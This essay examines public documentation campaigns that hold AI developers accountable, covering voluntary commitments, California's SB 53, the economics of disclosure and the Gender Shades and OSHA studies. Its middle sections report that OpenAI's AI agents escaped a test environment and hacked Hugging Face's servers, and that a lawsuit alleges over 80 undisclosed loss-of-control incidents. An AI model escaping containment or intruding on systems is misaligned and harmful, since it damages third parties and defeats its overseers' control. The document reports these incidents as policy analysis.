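# Public documentation campaigns as a tool for holding AI developers accountable

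## What documentation campaigns are and what would count as success

A documentation campaign is an organised effort to change a company's conduct by publishing a record of what it has said, promised or done. Watchdog groups, academics, employees and legislators have used such records to press the companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of these campaigners cannot fine a company or hold back a product, so they publish in the hope that somebody with more leverage will act on the record.

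### The four tools

An open letter is a signed public statement that asks a company or government to act. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, and other groups used one to ask OpenAI seven questions about its plan to restructure. More than 10,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees. A letter like this may contain little evidence of its own, but it records what was asked, when and by whom, so anyone can later check whether the company answered.

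A commitment tracker is a public list of a company's promises with a judgement on whether the company has kept each one. The Midas Project also runs one, the Seoul Tracker. It covers the promises sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul and assesses the companies' progress on five components.

A scorecard is a published grading of several companies against the same criteria. One example is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an edition of a scorecard that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes repeatedly. The people behind a scorecard choose the standard, so a company that has promised nothing can still get a bad grade, whereas a tracker judges a company against its own promises. The two can overlap. The academic paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a set of promises as the criteria for a scorecard.

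Archived correspondence means letters and emails, within companies or between companies and outsiders, that someone has published and preserved. The Midas Project's The OpenAI Files is loosely related, since it collects reports and insider accounts of how OpenAI's leaders run the company. Internal messages are particularly valuable as evidence because their writers were usually not addressing the public.

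### Promises that nobody had the job of checking

These tools are much older than the AI industry. Campaigners began using them on AI companies because the companies had started making voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required them to make.

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). There were eight promises:

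- to test systems for security problems before release, partly with independent experts
- to share information about risks with governments, researchers and one another
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it
- to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks
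- to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do
- to prioritise research on risks to society
- to build AI that helps with large social problems such as cancer and climate change

An outsider can check some of these fairly easily, such as whether a company has published a report on its model's limitations. It is much harder to tell whether a company has "prioritised" a field of research, or how well it protects its model weights. The White House did not assign anyone to find out. It promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

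In a second round of promises, made at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. The news organisation Politico later disclosed that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

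The next month, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government later added more names. Each signer promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In a safety framework, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The signers agreed to set thresholds for the levels of risk they would treat as intolerable unless reduced and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model at all.

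That promise was far more specific than most of the White House ones and had a deadline, so it was well suited to a tracker. But the signers kept control of the checking. They agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing whether they follow their frameworks. A company could in principle comply by saying that outsiders take no part. The signers could also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

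### What SB 53 changed

California turned part of this voluntary system into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

*California SB 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It may do this in the system card, the document companies already release with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The law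 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a company's framework must address, such as how the company sets its thresholds and uses outside assessors, but the company still decides what rules to write on each. It can now be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks one of those rules, though only California's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. For the smallest company in the "large" category, one maximum fine comes to about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty also gives companies an awkward incentive to commit to less, so that they have fewer rules to break.

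*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as one in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the power to verify it. Verification was weak at first. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to meet opposition, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. In September 2026, California enacted two further bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system of AI auditing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that heads of AI companies were in Washington at the same time, endorsing a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

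Under SB 53, a watchdog that finds a gap between a company's framework and its conduct can now allege a breach of law rather than only a broken promise. But watchdogs can't get much of the new information. Companies send a state office reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and SB 53 exempts both from California's public records law. From 2027, the public will get an annual summary of the incidents with the companies' names removed. Outside groups therefore still work mainly from what companies publish, whether by choice or because the law requires it.

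### The audiences

A record puts pressure on a company only through people who can reward, punish or constrain that company. The Midas Project says it hopes to mobilise or inform employees, customers, regulators, investors and the wider public. Legislators and courts are also audiences for such a record.

Staff can object, leave or take what they know to people outside the company. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks if they tell the Attorney General about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Customers can buy from a rival, and investors can question management or sell. Legislators can use a record to justify a new law. They did roughly this in the opening findings of SB 53, where they said that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but that not all developers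 were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

Regulators can demand documents that campaigners cannot get. In September 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that Bonta's office is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. The subpoena followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

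Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a company's public statements can be used against it in a lawsuit. The complaint quotes OpenAI's safety promises as deceptive and cites the company's published reports against it, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, an outsider who had compiled every public disclosure would still have missed about two thirds of the incidents.

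### Disclosure, policy and practice

Saying that a campaign worked can mean that it changed a company's disclosure, policy, or practice. Disclosure changes when the company publishes more than it did before, such as a system card for a model that had none. Policy changes when the company rewrites its rules, perhaps by adding a threshold to its safety framework. Practice changes when the company acts differently, such as by running a test it used to skip or delaying a release because of the result.

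Campaigners usually care most about practice, which is the hardest to see from outside. Anyone can read new documents and rules, but mostly only people inside the company can tell whether engineers ran a test properly or whether managers would really stop a release. A scorecard built on public documents can therefore overrate a company that publishes an impressive framework and ignores it, and it will give no credit to a company that tightens its safeguards without telling anyone.

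In response to SB 53, OpenAI appears to have disclosed safety practices that it did not then follow. Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe the case in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, which the law requires. In it OpenAI said it would assess each new model on four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the system cards for these models contain no tiers.

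The Midas Project alleges that this broke the law at least three times. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and gave Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI made a public promise about that risk in the new framework without publishing an assessment to match. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally and left them out of the system cards.

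### The counterfactual problem

If a company changes after a campaign, we can credit the campaign only if we know what the company would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, and it is hard even to guess because AI companies are under so many pressures at once.

The months after the Hugging Face incident show how hard it can be to separate a campaign's effects from those of other pressures. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026. By 24 August it had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). On 26 August the company published a report describing more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. Bonta's office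 announced its investigation in September. The Midas Project's allegations about the missing tiers appeared on 14 September, and the subpoena followed on 30 September. When Bonta sued on 16 November, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. In response to Bonta's suit, a spokesperson pointed to steps taken since July: technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

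The dates help only a little in judging how much of OpenAI's response any campaign caused. The Midas Project's September allegations cannot have caused the steps OpenAI took in August. Earlier campaigns might have made the company quicker to respond, but the break-in itself is the more obvious explanation. For anything OpenAI did after September, the effect of the watchdog's pressure is hard to separate from the effects of the investigation, the lawsuits, the press coverage and the company's own interest in preventing its models from hacking it again.

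Laws cause the same difficulty, but more gradually. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Graders who saw those companies improve between two editions of a scorecard could not safely take the credit. A company may also publish a framework because its competitors have one and its customers have started to ask about it. And if campaigners prefer targets that look ready to give way, they will see many changes that would have happened anyway.

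A campaign can still have an effect when a change was coming anyway. It may bring the change forward by a year or make the new rule stricter than the company would have written alone, and it deserves credit only for that difference. A campaign can also succeed without anyone outside the company knowing, for example when managers drop a plan to weaken the company's framework because they expect a tracker to report it.

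## What theory predicts about public pressure on companies

Nobody can see what a company would have done without a campaign, so it helps to work out beforehand what evidence a successful campaign should leave. Economists and political scientists have developed several relevant theories by studying oil companies, restaurants and polluters, among others. Campaigns aimed at AI developers face the same problem of how people who cannot give a company orders get it to change.

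### Bargaining without the government

Campaigners can ask legislators or regulators to force a company to change, or they can pressure the company themselves. In *Private Politics*, Baron (2003) named the second kind of conflict "private politics". In these conflicts, the parties compete for public support and bargain over a settlement without relying on lawmakers or courts.

In 1995 Shell UK planned to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform, in the North Sea. As Baron (2003) recounts in *Going Head to Head*, Greenpeace activists occupied the platform for three weeks with journalists alongside them, and a boycott of Shell's petrol stations spread across Germany. Sales there fell by 20 to 30%. The German economics ministry said it would join the boycott, as a customer rather than a regulator. Shell dropped the plan in June. The company was an easy target because drivers could buy petrol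 elsewhere at almost no extra cost, and anyone who recycled their own rubbish could understand the complaint.

Beer drinkers can easily switch brands, but Jesse Jackson's campaign against the brewer Anheuser-Busch in the early 1980s failed. Jackson wanted the company to do more business with black-owned firms. Anheuser-Busch had a fairly good record on minority employment, and one of its black executives travelled to the cities where Jackson was speaking and held press conferences about that record. Jackson eventually backed down. A campaign can fail because the company has a good answer to the criticism, as well as because customers have no alternative.

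The effect of public pressure also depends on the structure of the industry. An article on the London School of Economics' American politics blog, LSE USAPP (2018), argues that boycotts should be common and often successful in competitive industries, where margins are thin and lost customers rarely return. In concentrated industries, companies can wait out a boycott, and regulators are more likely to settle the issue. AI developers fall somewhere in between, because only a few companies make the most capable models but they compete hard. Chatbot users can switch to a rival in minutes, while a business that has built its software around one company's model has more to lose by leaving.

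Activists can also offer to help companies. Baron (2012) distinguishes confrontational activists, who threaten a harmful campaign, from cooperative ones, who use their expertise to find changes that would benefit the company. For instance, a joint task force that McDonald's set up with the group Environmental Defense in the early 1990s identified 40 steps for cutting the chain's solid waste by 80%.

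Baron suspects that most boycotts fail, but warns against judging private politics by their failure rate. American presidents veto few bills, partly because Congress changes bills to avoid a veto. Companies may likewise change their policies to avoid being targeted, and a list of campaigns will not include those cases.

### The action cycle

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, divide the route from disclosure to a company's response into an "action cycle" with six parts:

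1. a disclosure system exists
2. it produces new information
3. users take the information in
4. they act differently because of it
5. the company notices
6. the company responds

Fung and colleagues studied laws that compel disclosure, such as food labelling laws. A watchdog usually can't compel anything, but its record has to influence companies through the same steps.

The cycle worked well for restaurants in Los Angeles County, which from 1997 had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where diners saw it when choosing where to eat. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Disclosure of medical errors has had much less effect. Patients often can't choose their hospital, and most ask their doctor or family instead of using published report cards.

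Fung and colleagues concluded from cases like these that disclosure is generally effective only when it becomes "embedded" in the routine decisions of both users and managers. Users need information that is valuable to them, that they can understand and that reaches them when they are choosing. Managers need to see how users have responded, understand why, and care about the result. If customers left an AI company over a broken safety promise without saying why, its managers might attribute the loss to price or a rival's better model.

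Few people will read a safety framework before opening a chatbot, but disclosure may still work if specialists use it. American banks must disclose their mortgage lending by race, income and area. Most borrowers probably never look at the figures, but advocacy groups used them to build cases against particular banks, and regulators considered them when banks wanted to merge. Fung and colleagues rate this system as highly effective. A commitment tracker could work similarly if a procurement office, a journalist or an attorney general used it routinely.

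Most records that campaigns publish will have little effect on companies. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive. Those policies had government backing, which most campaigns lack.

### Reading silence

Campaigners often find that a company has published nothing about the issue they care about. An economic argument known as unravelling implies that this should hardly matter.

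Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say as much or as little as it likes, but may not lie. If it says nothing, a buyer can reason that a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. The same reasoning works for every number above zero, so the box must be empty. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Once buyers think this way, a seller does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

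By this logic, people should assume that an AI company that withholds a test result got a bad one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* applied a similar rule, giving a company zero on any item for which it found no adequate public evidence from the company itself. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The argument depends on two conditions that AI companies often don't meet. First, buyers must be able to check the seller's claim, as Grossman's buyers can by counting the apples in a box. Outsiders can seldom rerun a company's safety tests on an unreleased model, so they can't rule out a false claim. Second, buyers must know that the seller knows what is in the box. If a company publishes no test result, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding the result or never ran the test. OpenAI's missing risk tiers are ambiguous in this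 way.

Companies can also have innocent reasons for staying silent. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights might help someone steal them. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that even when disclosure costs nothing, a company may stay quiet if its customers want different things. For example, an AI developer might prefer not to report how often its model refuses risky requests because some customers would like a stricter model and others a looser one.

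Readers' limited attention is a further limit. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of a salesman's many facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A company can do something similar by publishing a long system card and putting the most favourable results in a short press release. A scorecard makes this harder because its authors choose the questions, and readers can easily see a blank next to a company's name.

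Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which players with private information disclosed it only when it was favourable. Many of the players receiving the disclosures were not sceptical enough when information was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of research on real markets, likewise reports that unravelling often does not occur. So campaigners can't count on an audience to notice silence without help. Publishing a scorecard repeatedly might supply some of the feedback that the laboratory players lacked.

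### A simple model of compliance

These ideas fit into a simple model of a company deciding whether to keep a promise. Let *c* be the cost of complying, including any revenue the company gives up. If it breaks the promise, let *v* be the chance that an audience notices, *b* the chance that the audience then believes the record, and *L* the company's loss if it does. The company complies if

*c* < *v* × *b* × *L*.

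The right-hand side is the loss the company should expect from breaking its promise. Suppose *c* is $5 million, *v* is 0.5 and *L* is $20 million. If *b* is 0.4, the expected loss is $4 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so the company breaks the promise. If *b* is 0.6, the expected loss is $6 million and the company complies.

The tipping point in this example is a *b* of 0.5. A watchdog that raised its credibility from 0.1 to 0.4 would quadruple the expected loss but see no result. Another that raised it from 0.4 to 0.6 would appear to have persuaded the company, although most of the increase came from the earlier work. A campaign that seems to have failed may therefore have made the next one's success possible.

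The value of *b* depends on whether people believe the record, whether or not it is true. Greenpeace estimated that the Brent Spar held 5,000 tons of oil sludge, while Shell estimated about 100. Greenpeace admitted in September 1995 that its figures were wrong and apologised, but Shell had given in months before. An error like that can lower *b* for the group's next campaign, and experiments on whom people believe can help researchers estimate by how much.

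Because the three terms multiply, a campaign fails if any of them is close to zero. Even a perfectly documented breach achieves nothing if nobody reads about it, or if those who do have no way to hurt the company. Confrontational activists mostly try to raise *v*, *b* and *L*. Cooperative ones can succeed by lowering *c*, as Environmental Defense may have done by finding McDonald's cheaper ways to cut waste.

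Some demands are also much harder for a company to meet than others. Publishing a document it has already written takes little effort, while delaying a new model could mean losing a lot of revenue if a rival releases one first. The same pressure should therefore produce disclosure more easily than changes in practice.

Among other things, the model leaves out managers who keep promises because they think they should, and managers who refuse demands that would be easy to meet because they fear that giving in will invite more. The model's terms may also depend on one another. For example, the customers with the most power over a company could be the hardest to convince.

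### Withdrawing the promise

A company under pressure can also withdraw its promise. Let *w* be the loss from doing so, including the embarrassment of the announcement and any damage to trust. The company's loss is then *c* if it complies, *v* × *b* × *L* if it defies the campaign, and *w* if it withdraws. It picks the option with the smallest loss, so it withdraws when *w* is lower than both *c* and *v* × *b* × *L*.

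Here is the same example with *w* set at 3:

| Chance that the audience believes the record (*b*) | Expected loss from defying | Choice without a withdrawal option | Choice with withdrawal at a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | Defy | Defy |
| 0.4 | 4 | Defy | Withdraw |
| 0.6 | 6 | Comply | Withdraw |

If a company loses less by withdrawing a pledge than by keeping it, it will not keep the pledge, however credible the campaign is. More pressure will only lead it to withdraw the pledge instead of breaking it. Pledges to pause development are especially likely to be withdrawn, because a company that keeps one could lose its place in the market.

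Campaigners can respond by making withdrawal harder. *w* is close to zero if a company can quietly edit a web page, and higher if a tracker keeps the old version and reports the change. SB 53 has a similar effect because it requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. A developer can't drop its framework altogether, though it may still be able to remove a particular rule.

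Companies that expect this pressure may promise less. Suppose a promise is worth 2 to a company in goodwill. Without a tracker, the chance *v* that anybody notices a breach might be only 0.1. If *b* is 0.6, breaking the promise then costs an expected 1.2, so the company gains by making it even if it doesn't intend to keep it. If a tracker raises *v* to 0.5, defying costs 6, complying 5 and withdrawing 3. All of these exceed the 2 that the promise is worth, so the company does better not to make it.

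A company can instead make a vague promise, such as to test its models "where appropriate", so that readers will rarely be sure it has broken its word. If that cuts *b* to 0.1, the expected loss is only 1, and the promise is worth making again provided the vague version brings nearly as much goodwill. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends that commitments name a specific goal and say what evidence would show that a company has met it. Outsiders could check such promises much more easily, which also gives companies more to lose by making them.

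Tracking can also encourage companies to make specific promises. When outsiders can check promises, a company that intends to keep them gets more credit for making them. Grossman argued that buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. If audiences treated vague promises the same way, companies would gain little from making them. Whether tracking makes promises more or less specific depends on how closely the audience reads them.

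Withdrawing broken promises can raise a tracker's headline figure. If companies have kept 5 of 10 promises and then withdraw 4 of the broken ones, the share kept rises from 50% to 83%, although they have kept no more promises than before.

### Improving only what people measure

A company that does comply with public pressure may concentrate on the changes outsiders can see. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a version of this problem in their 1991 multitasking model, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time and the employer pays for measured results, the worker puts less effort into the unmeasured tasks. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on whatever the test leaves out.

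Scorecards can shift a safety team's effort toward work that graders can see. If graders give points for a published evaluation of biological risks but can't see how well a company monitors its own AI agents, managers have a reason to move staff from monitoring to evaluation. They have less reason if the work overlaps, for instance if both jobs use the same tools. The total effect could still be good if the scorecard persuades the company to hire more people.

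According to Goodhart's law, a figure that tracks something important tends to stop tracking it once people are pressured to improve the figure. For example, American factories had to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released. According to Fung and colleagues, journalists treated the totals as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters", which encouraged managers to cut pounds rather than the risk to people. Some companies may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic, and others merely changed how they estimated or defined their releases. Total reported releases did fall, which Fung and colleagues count as a real achievement, but the fall overstated the improvement in safety.

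Decoupling is a gap between a company's official policy and what its staff do. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt the formal rules that outsiders expect while everyday work carries on much as before. This can happen without any plan to deceive, as when a policy team writes a framework in good faith but engineers have no time to follow it.

In the compliance model, decoupling is a low-cost way to defy a campaign. If publishing a policy costs 1 and cuts the chance that anyone notices the underlying breach from 0.5 to 0.1, then with *b* at 0.6 the company's total expected cost is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. Complying would cost 5, and withdrawing would cost 3.

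Policies that exist only on paper can still gain force later. In the late 1990s the oil company BP promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 10% and presented itself as environmentally responsible. When it sought to drill in an Arctic wildlife refuge, a Greenpeace campaigner told a newspaper that BP's green image had prompted the group to hold it to its "implicit promises". Baron recounts that BP later left the lobby group campaigning to open the refuge. Fung and colleagues add that safety or environmental officers inside a company can use disclosure rules to win support for improvements they have long wanted.

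### Predictions the evidence can test

If these theories are right about AI companies, the following patterns should appear:

- Companies that a campaign names should change more than similar companies it does not name. The gap should be widest where customers, staff or regulators can do the company real harm.
- Disclosure should change most often, written policy less often and practice least, because the cost of complying rises in roughly that order. Laws that require disclosure would produce some of the same pattern, so it is weak evidence for campaigns unless the timing or the choice of targets also fits.
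- The same record should achieve more when it comes from a source the audience believes. The response should be uneven, with long stretches of no visible effect and then sudden concessions.
- Some companies should act before publication, once they know that a grade or report is coming. The factories that reported toxic releases promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. A study that starts its clock on publication day would miss changes like that.
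- If unravelling works, companies with good results should fill in the blanks on a scorecard first and the rest should follow. If it doesn't, the same blanks will remain in edition after edition.
- Where tracking gets stricter and withdrawal is cheap, companies should make fewer promises, word them more loosely or take them back. Researchers can test this only if they count the promises and compare their wording over time, as well as recording the share that companies keep.
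- Graded items should improve faster than ungraded ones. To tell whether safety has improved along with the grades, researchers need evidence that the graders did not use, such as incident reports, inspections or internal documents.

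## Studies that compare named companies with unnamed ones

Researchers have rarely been able to test whether the companies a campaign names change their AI products more than similar companies it doesn't name. The closest attempt concerns facial analysis software on sale in 2017 and 2018.

### The Gender Shades audit

Joy Buolamwini began the work as a graduate student at MIT, after having trouble with face detection systems. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, she tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results in the 2018 paper *Gender Shades*.

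The photographs researchers normally used to test such programs showed mostly light-skinned people, who made up almost 95% of one collection. A program could therefore score well overall while failing on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) from photographs of parliamentarians in six countries. Women made up 44.6% of it and people with darker skin 46.4%. They calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In May 2017, the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups was 20.8 percentage points for Microsoft's program, 33.7 for Face++'s and 34.4 for IBM's.

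The auditors didn't need the companies' help, because all three sold access to their programs to outside software developers. But they did warn the companies before publishing, following computer security researchers, who usually tell a vendor privately about a flaw before making it public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the companies the paper with the company names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018, and the auditors presented the paper at a conference two weeks later.

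Naming several competitors at once was deliberate. If an audit hides the names, the public doesn't know which companies to pressure. If it names only one company, that company's rivals have less reason to react. When three competitors can see one another's results, each has to worry that the others will fix the problem first.

### The re-test

On 21 August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) compared the three companies named in *Gender Shades* with two that were not, Amazon and Kairos, a small facial recognition company. In the table, the "gap" is the difference between a program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

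| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

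The named companies cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points and their error rates on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. These figures understate the relative improvement. Microsoft, for example, eliminated more than 90% of its errors. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so their gaps equal their error rates on darker-skinned women.

The audit probably influenced the named companies. Their programs improved most on the group that the audit had singled out and hardly at all on lighter-skinned men, for whom they already made few errors. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions.

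The effect of naming the companies is much harder to determine. The usual method, difference-in-differences, would subtract the unnamed companies' improvement from the named companies' improvement, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That calculation is impossible here because there are no 2017 results for the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos. In August 2018, both did better overall than IBM and Face++ had in 2017, and only slightly worse than Microsoft had. They may have been improving quickly from a worse position, or not improving at all.

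A rough check of the figures suggests that Amazon probably improved less than the named companies. Its program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women in 2018. To have matched even IBM's improvement, the smallest of the three, it would have had to start at about 49%, close to the 50% error rate expected from guessing. The worst program in the 2017 audit started at about 35%. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, which is less implausible.

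Even if the named companies improved more, something other than the naming could explain it. The auditors had chosen IBM, Microsoft and Face++ partly for their market share and influence. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit. Kairos's chief executive had written an article about the problem, so the publicity had clearly reached the company without naming it, which makes Kairos a poor comparison for the named companies.

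The named companies had also received a private report. IBM released its new version 66 days after the December notice and only two weeks after the *New York Times* article, so it had probably done most of the work before the findings became public. IBM may have been rushing to have a fix ready for publication, but its engineers may also have fixed the flaw simply because they learned about it, or have been working on it already. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group of companies that received the private report and knew that nobody would publish it.

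Microsoft released its new version after 189 days and Face++ after 190. The one-day difference fits the idea that competitors watch each other, although it could be a coincidence.

### A narrow fix, and what happened to the products

The companies' programs may also have improved more on the faces in the test than on faces in general. *Gender Shades* contained enough information for a company to rebuild the benchmark and tune its program to it. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged this and suggested repeating the test on a different set of faces.

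IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The figures differ mainly because IBM counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident. Neither figure is false, but anyone who relied on IBM's announcement would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from recognising who they are, and recognition matters more when the police use the software. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM tried to fix the original problem by collecting a more diverse set of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr,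 but the people pictured had not agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, IBM shut down its facial recognition service and left the market. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until Congress passed a law on it. Microsoft later announced that it would retire its gender classifier in 2023, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

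These decisions changed far more than the new software versions had. *Gender Shades* may have contributed, since Amazon shareholders had cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling to the police, and then-Senator Kamala Harris in letters to federal agencies. But the protests were the more immediate cause, and Amazon yielded to them along with companies that the audit had named two years before.

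### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The strongest evidence on naming companies comes from American workplaces. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects them, standardised its rules for publicising violations. If an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions), the regional office was supposed to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. About 1% of inspections led to penalties that large.

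A factory with $41,000 in OSHA penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but it is more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference to measure the effect of publicity. OSHA had told only its own staff about the penalty threshold for publicity, so employers couldn't aim to stay just below it, and Johnson found no sign that inspectors were pushing cases to one side or the other.

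Johnson mainly studied the neighbours of these workplaces. The sample consisted of 9,761 later inspections of other facilities in the same sector within five kilometres. Johnson's *Online Appendix* gives the steps of the calculation:

1. When a facility's penalties were just above the threshold rather than just below it, inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations at each neighbouring facility they visited.
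2. Regional offices didn't apply the rule consistently, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points.
3. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, which is about 1.7 fewer violations.

The neighbours of facilities below the threshold averaged 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of 73%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, so the true effect could be less than a fifth of the average. But the interval excludes zero, and the improvement lasted for the three years that Johnson followed.

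The effect shrank with distance, but within 50 kilometres a press release still led to about 0.7 fewer violations. In an earlier draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) reported that facilities in other sectors did not respond at any distance. Johnson also found 47% fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents among the neighbours of facilities just above the threshold, which suggests that the neighbours had become safer and not just better at passing inspections.

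Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to prevent as many violations as one press release does. The number depends heavily on which facilities are counted. The draft considered only inspected facilities within five kilometres and put it at 40 or more. Either way, a press release costs much less than the inspections.

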